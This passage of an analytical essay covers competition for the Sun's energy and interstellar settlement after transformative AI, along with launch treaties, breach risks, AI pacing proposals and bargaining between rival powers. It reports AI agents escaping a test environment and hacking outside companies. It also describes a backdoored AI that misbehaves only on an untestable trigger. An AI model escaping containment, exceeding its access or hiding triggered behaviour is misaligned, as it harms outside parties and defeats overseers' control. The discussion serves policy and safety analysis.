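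The long case allows 72 years, but the extra time helps the followers at least as much as the leader, because they can copy almost anything in a few years, while output doubles only every two years. In the more than eighty years that nuclear weapons have existed, nobody has conquered a country that had them.

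## Conquest in space: one owner of the Sun's energy

Rivals who can't disarm one another on Earth may still compete for the Sun's energy. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light falls on Earth, so anyone who builds enough collectors in space will have more energy than everyone on the ground combined. Jordan Stone has published the fullest account of how this could leave one power in charge before anyone reaches another star.

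### Three stages of competition

In Stone's model, the first chance to take control comes on Earth, where somebody might dominate the planet's resources through the most powerful AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the powers compete to control a Dyson swarm and, with it, the Sun's energy. If several of them still share that energy afterward, they compete for the galaxy, and whoever reaches the most star systems first has the best chance of controlling it.

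Stone doesn't expect the last stage to produce a winner. Several powers with swarms could all send fast probes, and a settled star would be hard to take. Stone guesses that a defender needs only about a fifth as much energy as an attacker, partly because an attacker 100 light-years away must wait a century after a strike lands to learn whether it worked.

Stone thinks the long-term future has about a 70% chance of being decided on Earth, about a 30% chance of being decided in the solar system, and very little chance of being decided later. These numbers are Stone's judgement and don't come from a calculation. Stone also told a reader that the solar system stage might not matter very much.

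The order of the stages also omits the possibility that a slow probe leaves while powers are still competing for the Sun, decades before anyone finishes a swarm. Winning the second stage produces a singleton in time only if the winner is already strong enough to stop the probe when it is ready to launch.

### What a head start is worth

Stone expects a swarm to grow by the same feedback as in the Mercury model, with most of it appearing in the last few years, so a small early lead becomes a large one. In Stone's comparison of two builders, the first has about five times the second's energy after 36 years. If collectors double every seven or eight months, a lead of roughly a year and a half would produce that gap. If both kept building at the same ratio until they had covered the Sun, the leader would have about five-sixths of the Sun's output.

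Stone thinks the leader could then destroy the other swarm, perhaps with lasers or missiles, but admits it is unclear exactly how. If defenders had the same advantage around a single star as Stone gives them between stars, five times the energy would barely be enough to win. They would have minutes of warning instead of years, so the attack would probably be easier, but the weaker side would still have a sixth of the Sun's output to hit back with.

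A rival that starts late must spend far more than the leader did to catch up. Stone calculates that a builder's collectors cover about 80 times their original area after four years of feedback and about 150 times after five. If the leader began by spending $500 million, a rival who noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. However, Stone's two multiples don't fit a constant doubling time. Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling about every 7.6 months, which would give 240-fold growth after five years rather than 150-fold. The cost of catching up also depends heavily on the doubling time. If the collectors doubled once a year, the rival could catch up after four years for $8 billion, which many governments could afford. If they doubled every month, it would need 280 trillion times the leader's original investment.

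Stone's figure for the energy at stake also looks ten times too low. Stone says a thousandth of a swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth, but a thousandth of the Sun's output is about 20 billion times the world's present energy supply, or about 7 billion times if collectors turn a third of the light into useful energy. Stone is right that a builder who has built a thousandth of a swarm is about 80% of the way to a full one, since only ten of roughly fifty doublings remain.

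For the first launch, an earlier milestone matters more, when industry in space has more energy than Earth could ever supply. With Binder's panels, Earth could supply at most about 6,000 terawatts. The collectors that could launch a slow 500-ton replicator would supply about 13 terawatts, so they would have to double about nine more times to exceed that. The table adds this milestone to the three intervals and shows a builder's lead over a rival who started one or five years later with the same equipment.

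| Interval | First launch | Space passes Earth's energy limit | Full swarm | Advantage from a 1-year lead | Advantage from a 5-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | About 3 years | About 4 years | About 6 years | 4,096 times | Leader finishes before the rival starts |
| Middle | About 21 years | About 30 years | About 58 years | 2 times | 32 times |
| Long | About 72 years | About 90 years | About 146 years | 1.4 times | 6 times |

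In the middle case, a slow probe could leave about nine years before the owner of the solar industry has more energy than Earth could supply. That may be too late for the owner to stop someone determined to launch, but it leaves about 70 years to send a faster probe that would reach Alpha Centauri first.

### The Sun before the stars

Stone argues that a power that wants the whole galaxy shouldn't launch early anyway. Stone compares two rivals around 2040. One sends a self-replicating probe to Alpha Centauri to build a swarm there and spread to other stars. The other builds a swarm around the Sun and uses it to launch probes to thousands of stars. Stone expects the second to win because its plan is cheaper to start, reaches the rest of the galaxy sooner and is harder to disrupt. If the first rival pushes its probe with lasers, the second can interfere, and can later block the light the probe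 needs for braking. If the probe uses rockets, the trip will probably take close to a century.

The middle case supports Stone. A probe that leaves in year 21 at 5% of light speed arrives around year 108. By then, a swarm around the Sun has been running for half a century. Starting from one 500-ton replicator, the colony needs about 59 doublings to process as much material as Mercury contains. At one doubling a year, it finishes its swarm more than a century after the Sun's is complete. Even in the long case, the Sun's swarm is ready about 13 years before the probe arrives.

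This is a good argument against launching early to win the galaxy. It applies much less to a group that expects to lose at home and would be content with one star. That group might even hurry to launch, because escape becomes much harder once somebody else owns the Sun's energy.

### Doubts about the head start

One reader replied to Stone that growth on Earth would probably settle the matter first, because there might be enough room here for an economy with accelerating growth to dominate without going to space. Binder's limit on energy makes this less convincing. Unless growth speeds up about as fast as in Davidson's squared formula, solar panels would cover the land before the leader had pulled far ahead.

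Another reader agreed that a one-year gap could be decisive, and concluded that nobody would allow one. Any power able to build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, and all of them would be racing to. The reader compared waiting a year to the United States choosing not to grow for a century. Stone answered that a weaker power could still get ahead by making an early investment in space that others thought ridiculous, or by turning to space while its rivals were struggling to survive.

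Stone also describes a scenario in which one or two companies come to dominate asteroid mining, which no law clearly forbids. They start making solar panels to power their mines and end up about five years ahead of everyone else. In the middle case, that lead would give them 32 times a later rival's capacity, but only if governments did nothing for five years.

Governments might do nothing because they hadn't noticed. Stone suggests a builder could disguise its collectors as mining equipment, turn them edge-on to Earth or work on the far side of the Sun. Stone gives such concealment only about a 20% chance of working, and not for long. A third reader found even that implausible. Most of the technology doesn't exist, and developing it quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide. The collectors for one slow launch would also cover 4,200 square kilometres,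 and a telescope far from Earth could see them from another angle.

Stone points out that a leader could also lose its sunlight to a rival that builds closer to the Sun and shades the leader's collectors. At a quarter of Mercury's distance, a swarm needs only a sixteenth of the area it would need at Mercury to catch the same light. A dark plate there would reach about 1,060 K, too hot for ordinary solar cells but well below the melting point of iron. Stone doubts that several powers could share the Sun for long, expecting a race inward that the best design might win. The power that started first may not have the best design.

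Controlling the Sun's energy would not guarantee victory either. Stone admits that the owner of a swarm would have reason to fear a rival on Earth with much better AI.

### Blocking the way out

A leader in space might try to keep its lead by stopping everyone else from leaving Earth. In *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse asks whether orbital debris, accidental or deliberate, could make leaving impractical. The worst case would be a power that established self-sustaining industry in space and then stopped others from following.

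Moorhouse finds that accidental debris is very unlikely to trap anyone on Earth. A runaway chain of collisions is plausible if launches increase greatly and nobody removes the debris, and it could ruin the most useful orbits for satellites. But a departing rocket passes through the crowded region in minutes. Deliberate debris is a more serious threat, though Moorhouse thinks shielding would probably let rockets through eventually. Other countries would probably also notice the attempt and try to stop it. A power strong enough to defeat them all would have little need for debris, because it could take over Earth directly.

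The study is a rough research note that covers about the next two decades. Moorhouse is unsure how well shields would work, how launch costs will change and whether countries would agree to inspections. The study also leaves out sabotage of launch sites and attacks on rockets, which could be far more effective. Moorhouse later said that debris mattered much less than it first seemed, though the world probably still underrates it. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* adds that armed forces very likely already think about stopping launches, because they want to shoot down missiles on their way up.

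Even a perfect blockade would stop only rivals still on Earth. A rival with mines and factories among the asteroids could build its probe there, so the blockade would have to begin before rivals settled in space. The blockade would give its owner a large part of launch control but would not create a singleton, because governments on the ground would keep their armies and nuclear weapons.

### Who can reach space today

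Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026) calculate in *Outsourcing the final frontier* that SpaceX launched close to 80% of all mass sent to orbit in 2025, up from less than 10% in 2014. Its share of American launches by mass was 94%. In China, the state-owned company CASC had 93% of the domestic market.

SpaceX gained its lead by reusing its rockets and creating its own demand. In 2025, 72% of its launches carried satellites for Starlink, its internet service. Marcuzzi and Terzi report that people in the field consider SpaceX about ten years ahead of its competitors. They compare it to the East India Companies, which governments left largely alone for fear of helping foreign rivals. Britain took direct control of its company's territories only in 1858, after famine and financial crisis. The American government already depends on SpaceX similarly. When President Trump threatened to cancel the company's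 contracts, its chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to retire the capsule that takes American astronauts to the International Space Station.

A ten-year lead in rockets mainly lets the leader start with more machinery in space, and doesn't amount to a ten-year lead in self-replicating industry. SpaceX's largest rocket, Starship, is designed to lift 100 to 150 tons, so a thousand tons would take seven to ten flights and a million tons would take 7,000 to 10,000. Canales (2026), in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared. At that rate, launching a million tons would take at least 46 years. A rival that started with a thousand tons could grow to a million in ten doublings, which would take ten months in the short case and ten years in the middle one. Dominating the launch business therefore matters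 more when industry in space grows slowly, but slow growth also gives competitors time to build better rockets.

SpaceX now plans to put computing in orbit as well. On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellite radio in the United States, approved up to a million solar-powered data centres called Starmind. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX must launch the first by November 2033, a tenth of them by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Smith also cites a list of nine companies that plan to put data centres in orbit.

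The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX describing its proposed orbital data centers as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the energy of its star. The first design runs on about 150 kilowatts, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). A million of these would use 150 gigawatts, which is less than 1% of the world's present energy supply and about one part in 2.5 quadrillion of the Sun's output. Reaching the Sun's full output would take another 51 doublings.

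The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres across, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Griessel (2026), in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*, reports that computing in orbit could begin by 2027. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most, because SpaceX says its goal needs thousands of launches a year and Starship has reached orbit only twice. Canales used to work for Viasat, one of the companies that petitioned the regulator in the case, but the shortage of launches is real.

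Rockets would carry every Starmind satellite from Earth, so the fleet could grow only as fast as SpaceX could build and launch satellites. The feedback in Stone's model would begin when a company started making collectors in space from material mined there.

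## A treaty that controls interstellar launches

A company that wanted to build collectors from asteroid rock would already need its government's permission. Governments agreed to require this in 1967, when they signed the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, usually called the Outer Space Treaty. It is still the main law of space, but it was written with Moon landings and orbiting bombs in mind, and its rules fit a self-replicating probe badly.

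### What the Outer Space Treaty allows

No article of the Outer Space Treaty bans launching a self-replicating interstellar probe. Article I lets all states explore and use outer space, which presumably includes other stars, since the treaty sets no outer limit. Article IV bans nuclear weapons in orbit and on celestial bodies, but it does not ban fission rockets, which are not weapons.

Under Article II, no country can make any part of space its territory, even "by means of use or occupation", so a country whose probe settled Alpha Centauri could not lawfully claim it. But the probe would need rock and sunlight rather than legal title, and the law on taking these resources is unsettled. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), notes that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would break the treaty.

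Article VI matters most for private launches, because it requires companies to have "authorization and continuing supervision" from their government. Read strictly, this could bar governments from authorising a probe to Alpha Centauri, because nobody can supervise a machine there when a message and its reply take almost nine years. This is probably the best argument that the treaty already restricts such launches. But the article doesn't define how close the supervision must be, and a government doesn't need authorisation to launch its own probe.

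Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state keeps jurisdiction over any object on its registry, wherever the object goes. This covers the probe but may not cover its copies, since nobody on Earth would have launched or registered a copy built from material in another star system. Article VII has a similar gap because it makes a state liable for damage done by the objects it launches and their "component parts", and a later copy may be neither. Jurisdiction also has little practical effect if the probe does not respond to commands.

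The rules on openness are weak too. Governments must consult others before doing anything likely to interfere with their activities in space, but this wouldn't cover a probe's activities at Alpha Centauri, because nobody else is active there. They must report what they do only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". Article XII lets members visit one another's installations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, with reasonable notice and if access is reciprocal. A launcher floating in open space isn't on a celestial body, so nobody has a right to inspect it.

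Article XVI allows any member to leave the treaty with a year's notice. In the middle case, industry in space doubles once in that year. In the short case it grows about 4,000-fold, so a country could give notice while its launcher was hardly more than a plan. The notice would at least warn everyone else. Adding a launch clause wouldn't solve the problem, because an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

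### How agreement has gone since 1967

Later attempts at binding rules have done worse. The Moon Agreement of 1979 set fairly demanding terms for using natural resources in space, and its members promised to create an international regime for mining once mining was about to become feasible. It failed to win over the biggest space powers, according to *Space governance*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The agreement also covers only the solar system, so it wouldn't govern what a probe did after reaching another star.

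The Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles for exploring space, have been far more popular. On 19 October 2026, Uzbekistan became the 77th country to sign them, according to *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026). But the Accords aren't binding, and China and Russia have announced a lunar programme with rules of their own. The United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have also passed national laws that recognise private rights to space resources. A launch treaty would be harder to agree on than principles shared among friendly countries, because it would have to bind rivals.

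80,000 Hours sees some hope for a treaty because governments care little about gains that are centuries away, so they might readily give up their chances at other stars to look cooperative. Arms control may also be easier before anyone has built the weapon. Both arguments favour signing early. Once AI makes a launch possible within a few years, governments will no longer be willing to give up those chances so easily.

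### Waiting before settling the stars

The philosopher Toby Ord proposes in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and then hold a "long reflection", a period for working out what kind of future it wants before doing anything irreversible. A mass launch would be almost impossible to reverse, so the long reflection implies a moratorium on launches.

By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, delaying launches by a century for reflection would put only about a hundred galaxies, out of billions, beyond the reach of a probe travelling near the speed of light.

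In a 2025 paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest an agreement barring anyone from sending settling probes beyond the solar system without wide international approval. Superintelligent AI could then help people decide how to govern settlement before it begins. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a clause might be added to a new treaty without much objection, since few people in space law are paying attention to other stars. MacAskill has also suggested an exception for missions that inspectors have verified as scientific.

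MacAskill also recommends that major new laws expire, perhaps after 20 years, unless lawmakers renew them, so that early mistakes don't become permanent. Temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join Intelsat, the American-led satellite network, which began under interim agreements. But this recommendation fits a launch ban less well, because a 20-year ban that started with transformative AI would expire about a year before the first launch in the middle case. It would be safer to keep the ban until members vote to end it, and to set an expiry date only for the rules about who gets which stars.

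A treaty could also require every probe to answer messages from Earth, as 80,000 Hours tentatively suggests. Builders would then have to include a receiver in order to launch. The same profile warns that later events could erase the effect of any rule made now, especially if transformative AI changes who holds power.

Jordan Stone makes the strongest demands. Stone wants governance in place before the settlers leave, because any settled star system might start a galaxy-wide disaster. One such disaster is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Stone guesses that there is a 50% chance that physics allows it. Another is a self-replicating weapon. Stone is sure that somebody could build one and thinks it 75% likely that such a weapon could end a galactic civilisation.

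Stone's governance system would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to evade or overthrow. It would also have to identify every route to disaster, monitor them all and have the power to stop anyone. Stone admits that this sounds like God, and very authoritarian. A launch treaty would only keep everyone in one solar system while people worked out whether such governance was possible, or whether they wanted it.

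### Whether launch control would be a singleton

If every space power gave a common agency the right to approve launches, that agency still wouldn't be a singleton, because its members would keep their armies and the strongest of them could defy it.

To prevent this, the agency would need access to every large factory in space and enough force to destroy a launcher belonging to the United States or China. An agency with those powers could probably use them for much more than controlling launches. Governments might refuse to create it for this reason, and they might be right to refuse.

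The treaty's members could instead enforce it themselves, with each ready to destroy any launcher the others hadn't approved. This requires no common agency, but at least two powers must be able to strike anywhere in the solar system and be willing to risk a war over a probe that might not threaten them for centuries. If one power pulled far ahead in space, nobody could enforce the treaty against it.

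The political scientist Daniel Deudney would go further than a launch ban. According to Crawford (2022) in *Brightening the Skies*, Deudney thinks the danger of war is so great that people should give up colonising planets, mining asteroids and building large structures in space. Inspectors would then have little machinery to watch, but a country that cheated would face no competitors in the solar system. Crawford thinks better institutions could manage the danger, and proposes a stronger United Nations or a World Space Agency as early steps. Such an agency could run the inspections without the power to punish anyone.

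Launch control would remove the deadline for forming a singleton while it held, though it wouldn't prevent a war on Earth or a takeover by AI.

### How long treaties take

Talks tend to begin gradually, so the starting dates in the table are approximate.

| Treaty | Talks began | Opened for signature | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 1966 | January 1967 | October 1967 | Under 2 years |
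| Partial Test Ban | 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 5 years |
| Law of the Sea | 1973 | December 1982 | November 1994 | 21 years |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 1994 | September 1996 | Not yet | 32 years so far |

Only the Outer Space Treaty would have fitted into the three years of the short case. The Law of the Sea took 21 years, exactly the time the middle case allows. The long case allows enough time for any of them, including perhaps the Comprehensive Test Ban, if the countries holding it up ratify it.

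Diplomats based most of the Outer Space Treaty on a declaration that the General Assembly had already adopted in 1963, according to the UN space office's summary, *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. The treaty also needed only five ratifications to come into force, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs 44 named countries to ratify it, so any one of them can block it. A launch treaty could follow the Outer Space Treaty's approach and come into force once the few powers with industry in space had joined.

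A treaty's subject matters as much as its procedure. The Law of the Sea stalled largely because rich countries disliked its rules for mining the deep seabed, and diplomats had to rewrite those rules before it came into force. A launch treaty would face the same kind of dispute if it also divided up the asteroids, but not if it only banned launches.

AI might not speed up a treaty much. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that treaties can take years to negotiate even with superintelligent advisers, and legislatures would still have to ratify them. MacAskill expects widespread settlement to start perhaps only a few years after people realise it is coming. Countries that waited until then to begin negotiating would need to move as quickly as they did on the 1967 Outer Space Treaty.

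A better option is a treaty signed early that takes effect later. Forethought's example is a rule that applies once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. If energy use is a fair measure of size, the rule would take effect at about 0.2 terawatts in space. Launching a slow 500-ton replicator within a year would require collectors that supply about 13 terawatts, which is a little over six doublings later. Inspectors would have six years to get ready in the middle case and six months in the short one.

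### What a launch would reveal

Some launches would be almost impossible to hide. For example, the 500-ton replicator that uses a fission rocket both to reach 5% of light speed and to brake would release about 3 × 10²⁰ joules while accelerating, which is half of the world's yearly energy supply. If the burn lasts a year and a tenth of the energy escapes as heat, the rocket gives off about a terawatt. A main-belt asteroid would have to be more than 80 kilometres wide to absorb and re-emit that much sunlight, and astronomers routinely track asteroids there that are only a few kilometres wide. A ten-year burn would make the rocket a tenth as bright, but observers would have the whole decade to notice it.

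The fuel would be easy to notice even earlier. The rocket needs more than 5,000 tons of nearly pure fissile material, roughly three times all the highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium in the world. Asteroids contain only about ten parts of uranium per billion, so a builder in space would have to process one around seven kilometres across. A fusion engine would avoid this difficulty, if one can be built.

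A fixed launcher would be even brighter. On a track as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, the probe would take five to six hours to reach 5% of light speed. If the launcher wasted as much energy as it gave the probe, it would emit about 10¹⁶ watts during the launch, roughly as much heat as the sunlit Moon. Neighbours would also have had years to notice the track before the launch.

Inspectors need to find the fuel, the factory or the launcher before a launch, because treaty members who saw a launch would still have to chase the rocket to stop it. At a steady acceleration, the rocket with the one-year burn would be farther from its starting point after a month than Saturn is from the Sun.

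If the replicator weighs 30 grams, this kind of verification fails. With the fission brakes needed to stop from 5% of light speed, the probe would weigh about 105 grams. Launching it would take about 2.4 × 10¹³ joules, including losses, which a large power station produces in less than seven hours. No telescope could distinguish that launch from other activity in a solar system full of factories. Inspectors would have to look for the replicator's design instead, which means watching laboratories and the AI systems that work in them. Governments that would let foreign inspectors count their launchers might refuse this.

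The exception for scientific missions makes inspection harder for heavy probes too. An inspector would have to open every departing ship and decide whether the machinery inside could copy itself. A machine that can make 70% of its own parts might pass inspection and then copy itself by getting the remaining parts from spares hidden in another ship.

### How small risks of a breach add up

A launch ban fails if even one capable actor breaks it. If each of n actors has a chance p of doing so in any year, the chance of at least one breach in T years is

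1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

For 20 actors, each with a yearly chance of 0.5%, this comes to 99.3% over 50 years. The table shows how much the result depends on the number of actors and the length of the ban.

| Actors able to launch | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5 | 22% | 71% | 92% |
| 20 | 63% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |

To limit the risk of any of 20 actors breaking the ban to 10% over 50 years, each could break it only about once in 9,500 years on average. A long reflection that lasted centuries would require them to be even more reliable.

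The 0.5% is only an illustration, but the record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty provides a rough check on it. The treaty has about 190 members, with a combined total of around 9,000 years of membership since 1970. At least three of them, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, worked on nuclear weapons in breach of it, which is about one breach per 3,000 years of membership. At that rate, 20 actors would have a 28% chance of at least one breach over 50 years. But most members have neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb, so the rate among countries that have both must be higher.

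The formula also assumes that actors decide independently and that the risk never changes, and neither is likely. One country's breach could set off a rush by the others, and good inspections could make everyone more careful. An imperfect ban could hold indefinitely, but only if the risk fell quickly. For example, if the combined risk for the 20 actors began at about 10% a year and halved every five years, the chance of a breach would level off at about 50%, however long the ban lasted.

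Stone's argument about galactic disasters depends on the same arithmetic, so it has the same weakness. Disaster is nearly certain only if the risk stays steady or falls too slowly. The arithmetic also weakens the case for Stone's remedy, because a governance system with a steady yearly chance of failure will eventually fail too.

A breach needn't be final, since members might catch a slow probe. The number of actors able to launch is therefore probably the most important figure. If a launch requires thousands of tons of fissile material, only two or three powers may be able to attempt one for decades. If 30 grams is enough, far more than twenty actors could be capable of it.

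### Slowing AI to gain time

The other way to get a treaty in time is to delay transformative AI. Like sabotage, an agreed delay probably wouldn't lengthen the interval, but it would give diplomats more time to negotiate before the interval began.

People in the AI industry have begun to ask for something like this. On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories want the means to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The letter doesn't ask for a slowdown now.

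A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the incident led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to say that the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt.

In November, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a more definite plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, calls this a "speed limit" and notes that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Over ten generations of models, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 20 to 30 months, which is longer than the negotiation of the Outer Space Treaty took. But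 an American law would give diplomats that time only if developers in other countries slowed down too. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has had a cool reception outside Anthropic.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, had already objected to this kind of regulation in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks thinks product liability should discipline AI companies, not a system of official approvals. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Liability may work well when a product injures its users, because they can sue. It would do little about an interstellar probe, because nobody can collect damages from a colony that has stopped communicating, even though space law already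 makes governments liable for damage done by what they launch.

Governments could lengthen the interval by slowing industry after transformative AI arrives. MacAskill suggests international limits on how many chips or power stations countries build each year. In the middle case, limits that raised the doubling time from one year to two would delay the first launch from year 21 to year 32, enough time to negotiate two treaties like the Non-Proliferation Treaty in succession.

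Such limits would tempt each country to cheat while the other held back. MacAskill is fairly hopeful about this, because leaders who are already on top have little reason to want an economy that doubles every six months. Power stations are also hard to hide. If the United States promised to build only a limited number a year, China could count them and decide each year whether to keep its own promise.

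## A bargain between rival powers and their AI systems

Limits on chips and power stations might allow more time, but they wouldn't settle who gets the stars once launches begin. Two rivals could settle that in advance by agreeing on shares and setting up a common agency to enforce them. If the agency could stop either side from backing out, it would be a singleton formed without world conquest.

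### What a deal is worth

Suppose the stronger of two powers would win a conflict with 90% probability, and the conflict would destroy 20% of everything at stake. On average, fighting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the total to the stronger side and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to the weaker. They save the other 0.20 by not fighting. If they split the saving evenly, they get 0.82 and 0.18. In general, if p is the stronger side's chance of winning and d is the fraction that conflict destroys,

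stronger side's share = p(1 − d) + d/2

and the weaker side gets the rest. The split doesn't have to be even, since any share between 0.72 and 0.92 for the stronger side leaves both at least as well off as fighting.

This range is wider if both sides are cautious. If each side valued its share at the square root of its size, so that each additional galaxy mattered less than the one before, the weaker side would accept as little as 0.8% of the total to avoid a fight, and the stronger side as little as 65%.

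The table shows how the even split changes with the kind of contest the two sides expect.

| Contest | Stronger side's odds | Destroyed | Stronger side: fight or deal | Weaker side: fight or deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 90% | 20% | 0.72 or 0.82 | 0.08 or 0.18 |
| Both sides see everything | 100% | 20% | 0.80 or 0.90 | 0 or 0.10 |
| Gamble at top speed, resources 5 to 1 | 83% | 20% | 0.67 or 0.77 | 0.13 or 0.23 |
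| Weaker side has a secret early probe | 85% | 20% | 0.68 or 0.78 | 0.12 or 0.22 |
| Race that wastes little | 90% | 2% | 0.88 or 0.89 | 0.10 or 0.11 |

In an open race, the side with more resources wins, so full transparency reduces the weaker side's chance of winning to zero. The weaker side still gets a tenth of the prize in the deal, but only because a fight would destroy part of the prize.

Once probes fly at the highest speed they can survive, extra resources no longer guarantee a win. Sandberg compares probes launched in this situation to "lottery tickets" and puts the chance of winning at the ratio of the two sides' resources. That ratio can't be the exact probability, because it would make two equal sides both certain to win. The table therefore uses the weaker side's share of the combined resources.

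The fourth row assumes that a secret early probe would add five percentage points to the weaker side's odds. This is worth four points in the deal, even if the probe never launches. But the weaker side has to convince its rival that the probe exists, and once convinced, the rival can search for it or prepare a faster one.

The last row matters if Sandberg is right that a race would use up few resources. Avoiding the race would then save almost nothing, and the main reason to make a deal would be to avoid a war.

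### Why rivals fight anyway

Since fighting is costly for both sides, there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops rational leaders from finding it. He thinks the usual answer, that no world government exists to prevent wars, is incomplete because it doesn't explain why leaders would choose a costly war over a deal.

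Rivals may fail to reach a bargain because the prize can't be divided, as when only one prince can sit on the throne of Spain. Fearon finds this the least convincing explanation, because states can usually compensate the loser or take turns. Galaxies are especially easy to divide. An 82% share of the 762 million within reach of the 2013 plan's fusion probes would be 625 million. Supreme power on Earth is harder to divide, but rivals could share it by agreeing on what the ruler must do.

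A more serious obstacle is that leaders know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and they gain by exaggerating it. If the weaker side in the example convinces its rival that its chance of winning is 20% rather than 10%, its share of an even split rises from 0.18 to 0.26. The stronger side knows this, so it may doubt the weaker side's claims even when they are true. A moderate disagreement about the odds would still leave room for a deal. The stronger side could offer up to 0.28, and the weaker side would do better to accept unless it thought its chance of winning was above 35%.

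The main obstacle to such a bargain is the commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one of them will later be able to gain by breaking it.

### When the odds are moving

Suppose the stronger side's odds are 60% today and will be 95% in a year, and that a conflict would still destroy 20%.

| | Stronger side fights | Weaker side fights | Even split of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
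| Today, at 60% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.58 and 0.42 |
| In a year, at 95% | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.86 and 0.14 |

Both sides would gain by agreeing today to a 0.58–0.42 split. But in a year the stronger side could get 0.76 by fighting, so it would have no reason to leave its rival more than 0.24. The weaker side can get 0.32 by attacking now. Unless something can hold the stronger side to its promise, the weaker side attacks, and both end up with less than the deal would have given them.

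In this example, the weaker side prefers to attack if the odds will shift by more than d ÷ (1 − d), which is 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth of the total. For the 35-point shift above, it prefers to wait if war destroys more than about 26% of the total. More destructive weapons could therefore make this war less likely.

The danger comes from the side that is falling behind. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that a rising state in models like Fearon's wants peace so that its power can keep growing. It adds that weak but rising states have gone to war anyway, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

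Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism explains preventive wars, wars that start because striking first is an advantage, and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power. Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 is an example of the last kind. Asteroids and orbits close to the Sun would also affect future bargaining power, because whoever got them could build more industry and then demand more.

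A rising power could normally reassure its rival by making concessions in advance, but nobody can hand over another star before there are probes to reach it. The rising power could hand over chips or factories instead, which would also slow its own rise.

If industry doubles every month, a seven-month lead becomes a 128-fold advantage, so a 35-point swing in one year is plausible. A swing that large would probably require a new weapon if industry doubles only once a year. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because of the commitment problem. The proposal in *AI 2040* would reduce that risk by slowing the shift in power. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a plan in which the United States and China verifiably ban runaway AI progress and use the extra decade partly to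 spread the technology's power more widely.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. The example supports this, since the even split gives the weaker side 0.42 at the start of the year but 0.14 at the end. However, the AI that could enforce such an agreement may not exist until after the odds have changed.

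### Machines that keep promises

Unlike a government, an AI system might be able to prove what its goals will be next year. Each side could give the other a copy of the program that will make its decisions, and the other side's engineers could check that the program will keep the deal.

Today's AI systems are neural networks, though, which nobody can read like ordinary code. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) suggest running copies of a system through many simulated situations while other AIs examine its internals. A dishonest builder could still train the system to misbehave only when it sees something the testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Inspectors would therefore have to find the trigger inside the network or supervise the system whenever it met an input they hadn't been able to test.

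The rivals could build a joint successor instead of inspecting each other's systems. This AI's first priority would be to carry out the deal, even if either government later ordered otherwise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could design such systems together and give them enough military power to enforce the compromise. In the example, the joint successor would have to restrain a side with a 95% chance of beating its rival, so it would probably need to control most of that side's own forces.

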